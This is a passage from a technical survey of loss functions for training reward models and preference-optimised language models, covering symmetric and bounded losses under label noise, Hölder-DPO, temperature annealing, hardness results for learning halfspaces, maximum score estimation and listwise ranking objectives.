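|S_T(r) − E(r)| ≤ e^(−δ/T) + P(|u| < δ),

where the last term is the share of pairs with a score difference smaller than δ. If 2% of pairs have a difference below 0.1 and T = 0.02, the gap is at most 2.7 percentage points.

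Now let r_T be the reward in the class with the lowest sigmoid risk and r* the one with the lowest ranking error. Since S_T(r_T) ≤ S_T(r*),

E(r_T) − E(r*) ≤ [E(r_T) − S_T(r_T)] + [S_T(r*) − E(r*)].

The bound above applies to each bracket. If we lower T toward 0 and set δ = √T, the exponential terms vanish. If the share of near-ties vanishes too, the ranking error of r_T approaches the lowest in the class. This argument doesn't require the class to contain the ideal reward or the preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

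It does require that scores can't shrink to zero along with the temperature. If 45% of the pairs in the length example are padded instead, positive weights rank 45% of the pairs wrongly and negative weights 55%. But the sigmoid risk is lowest at a negative weight, w = −4.2T, where it is 0.31, compared with 0.45 for large positive weights. Lowering T moves the minimizing weight closer to zero but keeps it negative, so the model still ranks 55% of the pairs wrongly. If w can only be 1 or −1, the positive weight has the lower risk once T falls below about 0.022.

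Fixing the spread of a neural network's scores would help, but a few extreme scores could account for all the spread while most pairs stayed nearly tied. A developer can instead check the trained model for near-ties. If the class allows any reward to be scaled up and r* has no exact ties, the second bracket can be made as small as we like, so only near-ties under r_T matter. In the example, 55% of the pairs have a score difference of only 0.21T, which is a clear warning. The check assumes that training has found the global minimum, which is hard to do with a non-convex loss, as the next section discusses.

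The size of the scores also affects the pair-by-pair bounds of the last section. Zhong shows that for the sigmoid loss on a neural network with bounded weights, the lowest attainable risk at an input depends on the largest score allowed there. If every pair can have a score difference of up to K, the coefficient on the excess sigmoid risk is 2/tanh(K/(2T)), which is 4.3 when K = T and almost exactly 2 when K = 10T. The bound is linear, like the hinge loss's, although the sigmoid loss is smooth. But it still includes the minimizability gaps, so it can't replace the argument above.

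### Symmetric losses and random label flips

The sigmoid and ramp losses are also symmetric, meaning that ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u) is a constant K (here 1). Capping the hinge loss at 2 makes it symmetric, but capping it at 1 or 3 does not.

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, give a short proof that random flips don't matter to such losses. Suppose each label flips with probability ρ below one half. If R(r) is the risk of a reward on the clean labels, its risk on the flipped labels is

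(1 − ρ) R(r) + ρ [K − R(r)] = (1 − 2ρ) R(r) + ρK.

The flips shrink the difference in risk between any two rewards by the same factor, so they don't change the minimizer in any reward class. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) prove a converse in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*. The loss must be symmetric if flips at every rate below one half preserve the order of all predictors by risk on every distribution, including predictors that choose their scores at random.

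They also show that the only convex symmetric losses are straight lines. If ℓ is convex, so is ℓ(−u), but symmetry makes ℓ(−u) equal to K − ℓ(u), which is concave. A function that is both convex and concave is a straight line. This leaves the unhinged loss 1 − u, up to scaling and a constant.

The logistic loss contains a straight line of this kind. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that any loss splits uniquely into a symmetric part and a part that doesn't depend on the label. For the logistic loss, the split is

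log(1 + e^(−u)) = −u/2 + log(2 cosh(u/2)).

The first term rewards a correct ranking, and the second penalizes large score differences in either direction. Random label flips multiply the first term by 1 − 2ρ and leave the second unchanged. Noise therefore strengthens the penalty relative to the reward, which is why flipping 10% of the labels could change the logistic ranking in the four-pair example.

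Bounding a loss and making it symmetric address different problems. The Savage loss, which is the square of the sigmoid loss, is bounded but not symmetric. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* compared it with symmetric losses by training small neural networks on two sets of examples, one 65% positive and the other 45% positive, with every example in the first set labeled positive and every example in the second labeled negative. On a mushroom dataset, the average AUC was 97.8 for the symmetric sigmoid loss, 89.0 for the logistic loss and 88.1 for the Savage loss. The barrier hinge loss, a convex alternative that is linear over a wide range of scores and rises steeply outside it, reached 98.4.

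The barrier hinge loss does not help with the length example, though, because it is convex and calibrated and so leads to a negative weight like all the others. Only symmetric, bounded losses, such as the sigmoid and ramp, deal with both problems.

The proof assumes the same flip rate on every pair. If the rate varies, a pair with flip rate ρ counts in proportion to 1 − 2ρ. In the original length example, suppose noise flips 45% of the labels on the 50-word pairs and none on the padded ones. A positive weight disagrees with 50.5% of the labels and a negative one with 49.5%, so even minimizing the ranking error directly would pick the wrong sign. Ghosh and colleagues show that the sigmoid and ramp losses tolerate uneven noise if some reward ranks every clean pair correctly and the temperature is low enough. Otherwise, they bound the learned reward's clean risk by the lowest clean risk in the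 class divided by 1 − 2ρ_max, where ρ_max is the highest flip rate. If ρ_max is 40%, the bound is five times the lowest risk.

### Symmetric losses for noisy preferences

Nishimori and colleagues apply these losses to reward models and, under the name SymPO, to DPO. They assume that labels flip at one rate when the clean label favours the first response and at another when it favours the second, with both rates below one half. They argue that unequal rates are no harder to handle than equal ones, because swapping the two responses flips the label without changing the loss. If the responses are swapped at random, the noise behaves like symmetric flips at the average of the two rates, weighted by how often each clean label occurs.

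This works only if the responses appear in random order, a condition they do not state. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer A to B, and noise flips 40% of the labels that favour the first response but none of the others. If A always comes first, it wins only 36% of the noisy labels, and no loss can recover the true majority from them. If the order is random, A wins 36% when it comes first and 76% when it comes second. The average is 56%, the same as under symmetric flips at a rate of 20%.

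The result therefore covers a labeller who tends to choose whichever response comes first, but not the paper's own example of a labeller who always prefers GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's, because that labeller is wrong whenever GPT-3.5's response is better.

Their rank-preservation theorem is the claim, discussed earlier, that minimizing any classification-calibrated loss keeps responses in the order of their true rewards. It fails for the hinge loss but holds for the sigmoid loss, and it rests on three assumptions:

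- The majority prefers the response with the higher true reward on every pair.
- Every pair of responses has a positive probability of appearing in the data.
- The minimization runs over all reward functions.

The researchers then prove that maximizing a rank-preserving reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, gives a higher expected true reward than the reference policy does. The result requires that the true reward differ between at least two responses and that the reference policy give every response a positive probability. The theorem doesn't quantify the improvement.

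The third assumption rules out a restricted reward class, but the result about flips doesn't depend on that assumption. Combined with a falling temperature, the result about flips is more useful for misspecified models than the rank-preservation theorem. Under uniform flips, minimizing the noisy sigmoid risk also minimizes the clean sigmoid risk, which is close to the clean ranking error at a low temperature. However, a flip rate of 40% shrinks differences in risk to a fifth of their clean size, so detecting them takes roughly 25 times as many comparisons.

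Nishimori and colleagues first tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits, with labels drawn from a Bradley-Terry model in which the reward is the digit's value. They trained a convolutional network on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes and measured how often it scored the larger digit higher.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
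| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

Misspecification probably doesn't explain these large gains. A network that can classify digits can represent the right order, and with unlimited data, minimizing the logistic loss would recover that order despite the flipped labels. The model trained with logistic loss more likely memorized individual wrong labels over its 100 passes through the data, which reduces a bounded loss by less.

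The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 20,000 comparisons each from Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini judged how often the trained model's answers were more helpful than reference answers. The experiment took only the loss function from ROPO, an earlier method that adds a sigmoid loss to DPO's logistic loss.

| Loss | HH, no added flips | HH, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
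| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO (logistic) | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| ROPO | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss beats DPO in every column, by 1.3 to 5.2 points. The scores are averages over ten sets of generated answers, with standard deviations of 1 to 2 points, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The experiment also provides little evidence about low temperatures, because with β = 0.1 the ramp loss is exactly linear until the log-ratios of the two responses differ by 10 nats, and the sigmoid loss is nearly linear over the same range.

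Random flips may also harm the order of a large reward model's scores less than their size. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH with the logistic loss after randomly swapping some of the labels. It reports that swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score difference for a DeBERTa model, and swapping 33% did so for Gemma-2-2B, but that ranking accuracy did not track this decline. This fits the theory, since flips pull the ideal logistic score differences towards zero without changing their signs.

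### Redescending losses and other defences

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, ask for more than a limit on the influence of a wrong label. They call a loss redescending if that influence falls to zero as the model becomes more confident that the label is wrong. DPO's loss isn't redescending, because the gradient weight on a badly misranked pair approaches 1. They prove the same for four DPO variants and propose Hölder-DPO, which minimizes

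−(1 + γ) p^γ + γ p^(1+γ),

where p = σ(u) is the model's probability for the observed label and γ > 0 sets how strongly the loss discounts unlikely labels.

The sigmoid loss is also redescending, although it isn't among the variants they analyse. It is closely related to the Hölder-DPO loss, which is −3p² + 2p³ at the default setting, γ = 2. Replacing p with 1 − p and adding the two expressions gives −1 for every p, so the Hölder-DPO loss is symmetric at this setting, and Ghosh and colleagues' proof applies to it directly. At γ = 1, the Hölder-DPO loss equals the Savage loss minus 1.

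In a test with GPT2-large on film reviews, with 40% of labels flipped, the average reward was 0.898 at γ = 1 and 0.942 at γ = 2. It peaked at 0.956 at γ = 6, where the loss is no longer symmetric, so symmetry can't fully explain the higher rewards. On OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, also with 40% of labels flipped, GPT-4 chose a 12-billion-parameter model's answers 64.7% of the time when the model was trained with Hölder-DPO and 60.2% when it was trained with DPO.

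The method can also flag suspect labels. It estimated that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic HH were wrong, and DPO trained without the flagged pairs beat Hölder-DPO trained on the full dataset. But the estimate assumes that a wrong label has almost no probability under the true preferences. When labellers split 60–40 on a pair, the minority label has a probability of 40% and isn't an error. Fujisawa and colleagues found that in many flagged pairs, both responses complied with a harmful request. Some of the 25% may therefore reflect disagreement rather than mistakes.

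Close calls are a problem for other methods too. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which gives less weight to labels that look unreliable, concludes from its simulations that no method can undo label flips on close calls. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates each pair's flip probability from the pair's features, which addresses the uneven noise that Nishimori and colleagues leave to future work. It proves that the corrected loss has the same minimizer as the loss on clean labels. However, its guarantee of learning the flip probabilities assumes an accurate initial reward model or policy, which is what the developer is trying to obtain.

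Another option is to keep the convex loss and remove the pairs whose labels would change the objective most if flipped. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) does this by removing the K pairs whose two responses have the most different features. This works on both earlier examples. In the length example it removes the padded pairs, and in the four-pair example it removes the (1, 0) pair, after which the logistic loss ranks all four pairs correctly. But it removes pairs whether or not their labels are right, so it may also discard the clearest comparisons in the dataset.

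### What a cap costs

The flat part of a bounded loss limits the influence of wrong labels, but it also prevents the model from learning from correctly labeled pairs that fall there. The table gives the size of the gradient on a misranked pair relative to its size at a tie, with T = 1.

| Loss | Bounded | Symmetric | u = −2 | u = −5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared hinge | No | No | 3 | 6 |
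| Logistic | No | No | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Unhinged | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| ROPO | No | No | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Savage | Yes | No | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | Yes | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.18 | 0.0007 |
| Ramp | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

*Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) argues, by contrast, that training should put more weight on severe mistakes and none on pairs that already meet the target margin. Among five standard losses, it favours the squared hinge.

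Whether a loss should ignore badly misranked pairs, where the model confidently disagrees with the label, depends on whether the model or the label is usually wrong. Suppose a half-trained model is confidently right about 95% of pairs and confidently wrong about 5%. If 20% of labels are flipped, 83% of the badly misranked pairs have wrong labels, and ignoring them makes sense. If only 2% are flipped, 72% of those pairs have correct labels, and the model has the most to learn from them. Anthropic HH is probably closer to the first case, and carefully checked data to the second. Even in noisy data, the correctly labelled minority of misranked pairs could include the fluent but subtly wrong answers that a developer most wants the model to catch.

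ROPO keeps some of the logistic loss so that a badly misranked pair always has some influence. As a result, its loss is no longer bounded or exactly symmetric.

The other drawback is that the scores no longer show how strong a preference is. Any score difference of at least T in the majority's direction minimizes the expected ramp loss on a pair. No finite score difference minimizes the expected sigmoid loss, so a 55–45 preference and a 95–5 preference both push the difference towards infinity. How far it gets depends on the learning rate, the length of training and any limit on the weights.

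A developer could partly repair this by fitting a curve that maps score differences to preference probabilities on held-out comparisons. But the curve can't distinguish a 55–45 pair from a 95–5 pair if training has given both the same score difference.

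## Annealing and the difficulty of non-convex training

In the length example, the sigmoid loss is lowest at large positive weights, which rank 90% of the pairs correctly, but gradient descent may never get there. Let w be the weight on length, T the temperature and u = w/T (in this example, u isn't a score difference). The average loss is

R(u) = 0.9 σ(−0.05u) + 0.1 σ(u).

| u | Average sigmoid loss | Pairs ranked wrongly |
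| --- | --- | --- |
| −20 | 0.658 | 90% |
| −1.9 | 0.484 | 90% |
| 0 | 0.500 | All tied |
| 1.9 | 0.516 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.483 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.342 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.106 | 10% |

The loss has a local minimum near u = −1.9 and a barrier near u = 1.9. Beyond the barrier it falls towards 0.1 but never reaches it. At u = 0 the padded pairs dominate the gradient, as they do under a convex loss. The slope there is positive, so a model that starts with a weight near zero moves left and settles near −1.9.

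### Lowering the temperature

Annealing tries to avoid such traps by changing the loss during training:

1. Choose a temperature that is high compared with the score differences. The sigmoid loss is then nearly linear, like the unhinged loss.
2. Minimize the loss at this temperature.
3. Lower the temperature, for example by half, and continue from the weights just found.
4. Repeat until nearly every pair lies on a flat part of the sigmoid, where the loss is close to the 0-1 loss.

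Starting training at a low temperature would leave most pairs with almost no gradient. At T = 0.01, the gradient for a pair misranked by 0.3 is less than a trillionth of the gradient for a tie.

Annealing works if the best solution moves gradually as T falls. In the length example, it jumps to w = 5 when T falls below about 0.85. Suppose w must lie between −5 and 5. At T = 10 the lowest loss is at w = −5. Once T falls below about 2.6, the local minimum is at w = −1.9T, so a developer who follows it down to T = 0.1 ends at w = −0.19, with 90% of the pairs still ranked wrongly. The barrier separates this minimum from the better solution at w = 5.

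If the model can rescale its scores freely, temperature doesn't affect which rankings minimize the loss. The loss depends only on the scores divided by T, so halving T has the same effect as doubling every score, and training can undo it by halving the weights. Temperature then affects only the starting scale and the speed of training. Fixing the length of the weight vector doesn't always prevent this rescaling, because if some feature is identical for both responses in every pair, training can shrink the score differences by shifting weight onto that feature.

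Random noise in training may help w escape the local minimum. The minimum and the barrier are only 3.8T apart in w, so they get closer as T falls. With T = 0.01, a learning rate of 0.01 and one pair per step, each 50-word pair raises w by about 0.012. Four such pairs in a row, which occur about two thirds of the time, are enough to move w from the minimum past the barrier. Large batches average out this noise.

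Restarts are a more reliable remedy here. If a developer draws w at random between −5 and 5 and trains at T = 0.1, 48% of starts lie beyond the barrier. Five starts all fail only about 4% of the time, and the developer can find a good result by comparing ranking errors. With a single feature, trying both signs of w is even simpler. Neither method scales to thousands of features, where there are too many directions to try and a random start may have almost no chance of landing near the best one.

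### Experiments with annealed losses

Nguyen and Sanner (2013), in *Algorithms for Direct 0–1 Loss Optimization in Binary Classification*, combined annealing with a search for better solutions nearby. Their method starts from a support vector machine and trains at T = 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005. Whenever it reaches a local minimum, it tries changing one weight at a time by up to a fixed amount, and resumes training from any point with a lower loss. This would solve the length example, where the local minimum at T = 0.5 is at w = −0.96. The search allows changes of up to 8, enough to get past the barrier to a lower loss.

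They counted training errors on standard classification datasets and compared the method with branch and bound, an exact search that they stopped after five minutes.

| Dataset | Examples | Logistic regression | Annealed sigmoid | Branch and bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast | 683 | 19 | 13 | 10 |
| Heart | 270 | 39 | 27 | 25 |
| Liver | 345 | 99 | 89 | 95 |
| Pima | 768 | 166 | 156 | 161 |
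| Cmc | 1,473 | 468 | 418 | 459 |

The annealed method made fewer training errors than logistic regression on all five datasets, and took about a second or less on each. So logistic regression missed better linear classifiers on ordinary data. But on held-out data the methods performed about equally well, unless the researchers added outliers. With 10% outliers, the annealed method had the lowest test error on five of seven datasets, usually by less than the variation between test splits. The experiments don't separate the effect of cooling from that of the search.

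In *A New Smooth Approximation to the Zero One Loss*, Hasan and Pal (2015) adapted the algorithm to a logistic loss in which the predicted probability of a label cannot fall below a small minimum. They found that the algorithm worked better when they tuned its own settings on validation data.

Results from neural networks are less encouraging. For image classification, *Smooth Loss Functions for Deep Top-k Classification* (2018) reports that annealing took a lot of engineering, because the learning rate and the penalty on large weights had to change with the temperature, and that a well-chosen fixed temperature worked just as well. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) used annealing to train decision trees with sigmoid gates. Training at a fixed low temperature was ineffective, but starting the annealing at an unnecessarily high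 temperature also hurt performance.

None of these experiments used preference data. Nishimori and colleagues did train language models on preferences with a sigmoid loss, but at a fixed, high temperature. The test suggested earlier starts from a trained reward model and searches for weights that rank more pairs correctly. That search could use a sigmoid loss whose temperature is gradually lowered, with the spread of the scores held fixed.

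### How hard the general problem is

A better schedule might solve the length example, but no efficient method can solve every such problem unless P = NP. The theorems concern halfspaces, which are linear classifiers that label a point by which side of a flat boundary it lies on. A linear reward ranks a pair correctly when the feature difference (preferred minus rejected) lies on the positive side of a boundary through the origin. Conversely, a halfspace example with features x and label y = ±1 can be written as a pair with feature difference y(x, 1), where the weight on the last feature is the classifier's constant term. The hardness results for halfspaces therefore apply to linear rewards.

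*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves that even if some halfspace labels 99% of the examples correctly, finding one that labels 51% correctly is NP-hard. The same holds if 99% is replaced by any percentage below 100 and 51% by any percentage above 50. Since guessing gets 50%, the result is about as strong as it could be.

Using a more flexible model, such as a neural network, doesn't avoid the problem. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) shows that if certain lattice problems used in cryptography are hard, no efficient algorithm can always do noticeably better than guessing, whatever kind of predictor it outputs. This holds even when the best halfspace's error rate shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*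 (2015) had already ruled out efficient algorithms whose error is always within a constant factor of the best halfspace's, under an assumption about random logical formulas.

A margin makes the problem easier, but solving it can still take a very long time. Suppose that every feature difference has length at most 1. The benchmark is the lowest error rate that any weight vector of length at most 1 can achieve when a pair counts as an error unless its score difference exceeds γ. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2019), in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin*, give an algorithm whose error rate is at most 1.01 times this benchmark, plus a small constant ε. Its running time grows roughly as 2^(1/γ²). They also show that any algorithm that outputs a halfspace and guarantees a constant factor needs nearly that long, under a standard assumption about the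 difficulty of logical puzzles. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 2^(1/γ²) is 16 for γ = 0.5 but about 10³⁰ for γ = 0.1. The difficulty is computation rather than data, since a number of comparisons proportional to 1/(ε²γ²) is enough to identify a good weight vector. Minimizing the hinge loss avoids the long running time, but its guarantee, (B + 1)ν with B = 1/γ, gets worse as the margin shrinks.

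These theorems are about the worst case. Their proofs construct datasets that encode problems such as finding a large group of mutually connected points in a network. The theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every dataset, but preference data isn't constructed this way, so they don't show that a typical preference dataset is hard.

### Gradient descent on well-behaved data

Getting very close to the lowest error rate of any halfspace is hard even when the features follow a Gaussian distribution. According to Tiegel, the best known algorithm takes time d^(O(1/ε²)) to get within ε of that rate with d features, and the lattice assumption implies that no algorithm can do much better. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends a related result to boundaries through the origin, the case that matters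 for a reward model. Under a similar assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm always gets within 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) of the lowest error rate, for any c > 0. This quantity shrinks so slowly as d grows that the theorem has little bearing on a particular model. With 4,096 features, 1/√(log d) is still about 0.35.

Getting within a constant factor of the lowest error rate is much easier, and the sigmoid loss can do it. In *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020) assume that the features are spread out in every direction, without sharp concentrations. They keep the weight vector at length 1 and run stochastic gradient descent on the sigmoid loss at a fixed temperature T. If T is high enough relative to the lowest error rate, every point where the gradient is zero lies within an angle proportional to T of the best direction or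 its opposite. Comparing error rates then identifies the good solutions.

The argument also explains why T mustn't be too low. The gradient comes mainly from pairs whose score difference is within about T of zero. When the features are well spread, the share of such pairs is proportional to T. If the best rule's error rate is small compared with that share, correct labels outweigh wrong ones among these pairs and turn the weights towards the best direction. At a lower temperature, all of these pairs could have wrong labels. The best T therefore depends on the lowest error rate, which the developer doesn't know, so the method trains at several temperatures and keeps the weights that make the fewest errors. It never lowers T within a run.

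The proof's constants are so large that, for Gaussian features, its central lemma is informative only if the best rule gets fewer than one pair in a billion wrong. A tighter analysis could surely improve on that. The result is better evidence about how the error scales than about how large an error a developer should expect.

Convex losses can't match this scaling. The same paper constructs a single pattern of label flips on Gaussian data for which minimizing any convex loss of the usual kind results in an error rate of at least order opt × √log(1/opt), where opt is the lowest error rate. The flipped labels are far from the origin, where they have the most influence on a convex loss. At opt = 1% the extra factor is only about 2, ignoring constants. With heavier tails it can be larger, so the case for a non-convex loss is strongest when a few feature differences are extreme, as in the length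 example. But the guarantee doesn't cover that example, because its feature differences take only two values.

Results are better when the wrong labels come from disagreement rather than an adversary. Under Massart noise, some halfspace gives the more likely label for every example, and the other label has probability at most η, where η is below one half. For preferences, this means a reward in the class ranks every pair as the majority does, and labellers are never too close to evenly split. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) shows that with well-spread features and a low enough temperature, gradient descent on the sigmoid loss gets as close as desired to the best halfspace. An extension lets the split approach 50–50 near the boundary, which suits preferences better because labellers disagree most about responses of similar quality.

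These guarantees do not hold without assumptions about the features. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) shows that minimizing a convex loss can fail under Massart noise, even with a margin. Its constructions also imply that for any loss, convex or not, some dataset has a stationary point far from the best halfspace.

*Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) gives a different algorithm that does have a guarantee. It processes one example at a time and divides each update by the size of the current score plus the margin γ, which largely cancels the extra influence of examples with large features. The error rate is at most η + ε, and the number of examples needed grows as 1/(εγ)². However, η is the limit on label noise for the most contested example, so if one pair splits 51–49, the bound is about 49%,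 however clear the other pairs are. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) cites strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on η + ε in general. Chandrasekaran and colleagues partly avoid the problem with a second version, in which the noise limit is a known function of the true score and the bound depends on the average limit instead of the highest one.

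### Ramp losses and exact search

The ramp loss permits a different kind of training because it is the difference between two hinge losses. With s as the score difference on a pair,

ramp loss = [max(0, T − s) − max(0, −T − s)] / (2T).

Collobert, Sinz and colleagues used this in *Trading Convexity for Scalability* (2006) to train support vector machines with the concave-convex procedure. Each round replaces the second term, which is concave because of its minus sign, with its tangent at the current scores. For a linear reward, this gives a convex problem, and solving it is much like fitting the hinge loss without the pairs that the current model misranks by more than T. The tangent is never below the concave term, so no round can raise the ramp loss. Hasan and Pal note that the procedure also trained faster than a standard support vector machine.

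The result still depends on the starting point. In the length example with T = 1, minimizing the hinge loss gives a starting point of w = −1. No pair is misranked by more than 1 there, so the procedure leaves out no pairs and stops. If it starts at w = 5, it leaves out the padded pairs and moves to w = 20 or higher, which ranks 90% of the pairs correctly.

Given enough time, exact search finds the linear rule that misranks the fewest pairs and proves that no other linear rule does better. A mixed-integer program gives each pair a variable that is 1 if the model ranks the pair wrongly and 0 otherwise, and minimizes the sum. Branch and bound fixes these variables one at a time, uses linear programming to check whether any weights fit the choices so far, and abandons a branch once it has as many errors as the best solution found.

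Exact search can take too long to be practical. Nguyen and Sanner also describe a search that checks every boundary passing through as many data points as there are features. For the breast dataset, with 683 examples and 10 features, that means about 6 × 10²¹ boundaries. *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss* (2020) reports that a branch-and-bound program hadn't finished after several hours. Exact search could still be useful for checking a reward with a handful of features, but not for training one with thousands.

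### Maximum score estimation

Econometricians have worked on the same problem since Manski introduced maximum score estimation in 1975. His estimator chooses the weights that correctly predict the most observed choices, which Kitagawa and colleagues point out is the same as minimizing the 0-1 loss. Manski assumed that the option with the higher true score wins more than half the time, but he let the size of that majority vary freely between comparisons. The probabilities can therefore be misspecified as long as the order isn't. In the 60–60–99 example, maximum score estimation puts A first, while the logistic loss puts B first.

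The drawback is slow convergence. Kim and Pollard showed in 1990 that the error in the estimated weights shrinks only as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. When a logistic model is correct, its error shrinks as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes only four times as much.

Horowitz improved on this in 1992 by replacing the step in the 0-1 loss with a smooth curve whose width, the bandwidth, acts as the temperature. A logistic curve gives the sigmoid loss. The size of one weight has to be fixed, because rescaling the scores could otherwise cancel the effect of the bandwidth. If the bandwidth shrinks as n^(−1/5), the error shrinks as n^(−2/5) under standard smoothness conditions, so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as much data. With stronger smoothness assumptions and a suitable curve, the rate can come close to n^(−1/2).

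Horowitz shrinks the bandwidth as the dataset grows to ensure that the minimum of the smoothed loss approaches the right answer, while annealing lowers the temperature during training in an attempt to find that minimum. Horowitz's bandwidth stays fixed during training and halves only when the dataset is 32 times as large, whereas Nguyen and Sanner lowered the temperature by a factor of 100 in a single run. A developer may need both methods, because the smoothed loss is still non-convex and Horowitz's rates apply only if the search for its minimum succeeds.

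## Training directly on ranking accuracy

Maximum score estimation maximizes the number of correctly ranked pairs, but the gradient of this count with respect to the model's parameters is zero almost everywhere. Several other methods also optimize a ranking measure directly, and they differ mainly in how they obtain a usable gradient.

Direct loss minimization, a method from structured prediction, compares the model's prediction with the one it would make if every candidate's score rose by ε times that candidate's loss. When the two differ, training lowers the score of the second relative to the first. For a pair with score difference u (preferred response minus the other), the added term changes the prediction only when u is between 0 and ε. The training update therefore follows the gradient of a ramp loss that falls from 1 at u = 0 to 0 at u = ε.

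Kar, Narasimhan and Jain (2015), in *Surrogate Functions for Maximizing Precision at the Top*, build a similar ramp loss for precision at k, which counts the relevant items in the top k places. They also show that an earlier convex loss for this measure can fail even when a margin separates all relevant items from the rest. For k = 1 and two relevant items, that loss is

max(s₁, s₂, 1 + s₃) − s₁ − s₂,

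where s₃ is the score of the one irrelevant item. Scores of 10, 10 and 11 put the irrelevant item first and give a loss of −8. Scores of 1, 1 and 0 put it last and give −1. The ramp version subtracts only the larger of s₁ and s₂, so the losses become 2 and 0, but it isn't convex.

### Lists of responses

LambdaRank keeps the logistic loss on each pair but weights it by how much NDCG, a search-engine measure in which the top of the list counts most, would change if the two items swapped places. For the same difference in quality, swapping first and second place changes NDCG 5.3 times as much as swapping third and fourth. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) uses these weights to train language models on ranked lists of responses, aiming to adapt the models across languages.

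Another approach smooths NDCG itself. The measure jumps whenever two items change places, so *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) replaces it with NeuralNDCG, a differentiable approximation. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) approximates NDCG with a differentiable sorting network, which compares items two at a time and swaps them only partially. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) uses LambdaRank and two other objectives from document search.

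Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, and there these methods turn into familiar losses:

| Objective | With a longer list | With two responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LambdaRank | Logistic loss, weighted by the effect of a swap | Logistic loss |
| Contrastive | Probability of choosing the best response from the whole list | Logistic loss |
| ListMLE | Probability of choosing the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on | Logistic loss |
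| Smoothed NDCG | NDCG with soft positions | Sigmoid loss, if swaps follow a logistic curve |

The matches hold up to a scale and a constant, assuming the label indicates only which response won. So in the length example, the first three would rank 90% of the pairs wrongly, and smoothed NDCG would have the same local minimum as the sigmoid loss. With longer lists, the LambdaRank weights vary, but the loss on a single pair is still unbounded.

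Some work on language models is also unclear about which ranking it aims to improve. *AMaPO* (2025) defines ranking accuracy as how often the policy gives the preferred response the higher likelihood. It treats a higher likelihood for the preferred response as equivalent to a positive score difference for most methods like DPO, although the two can disagree for DPO.

### Pairwise and listwise targets

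A developer with long lists must choose between counting all misordered pairs equally and concentrating on the top of the list. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Surrogates*, compare AUC, the pairwise measure, with NDCG for items that are either relevant or not. If any scoring function is allowed, the same rankings are best for both measures, but a ranking that is nearly optimal for AUC may be further from optimal for NDCG. As the list length n grows, with relevant and irrelevant items in fixed proportions, their bound on the NDCG shortfall for a given AUC shortfall grows as n log n, while their bound on the AUC shortfall for a given NDCG shortfall grows only as log n.

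The asymmetry appears even when only one of nine responses is good. If the model ranks it second, AUC falls by 12.5 points and NDCG by 37. If the model ranks it last, AUC falls by 100 points and NDCG by 70. When the AUC error is small, the NDCG error can therefore be three times as large, but the AUC error is at most 1.4 times the NDCG error.

AUC and NDCG share an optimum, but if the reward class doesn't contain it, maximizing one can select a different reward from maximizing the other. Suppose each prompt has one good response and eight bad ones, and the class contains two rewards. One always ranks the good response second, and the other ranks it first on 80% of prompts and last on the rest. The first has the better AUC (87.5% against 80%), and the second has the better NDCG (0.86 against 0.63).

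Pu and colleagues also trained recommenders on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. A pairwise logistic loss reached an AUC of 0.9212 and an NDCG of 0.2349 over the top ten films. ListNet, a listwise loss, reached 0.9207 and 0.2434. The differences are in the direction the theory suggests, but they are small, and Pu and colleagues report no measure of variation between runs.

### Maximum rank correlation

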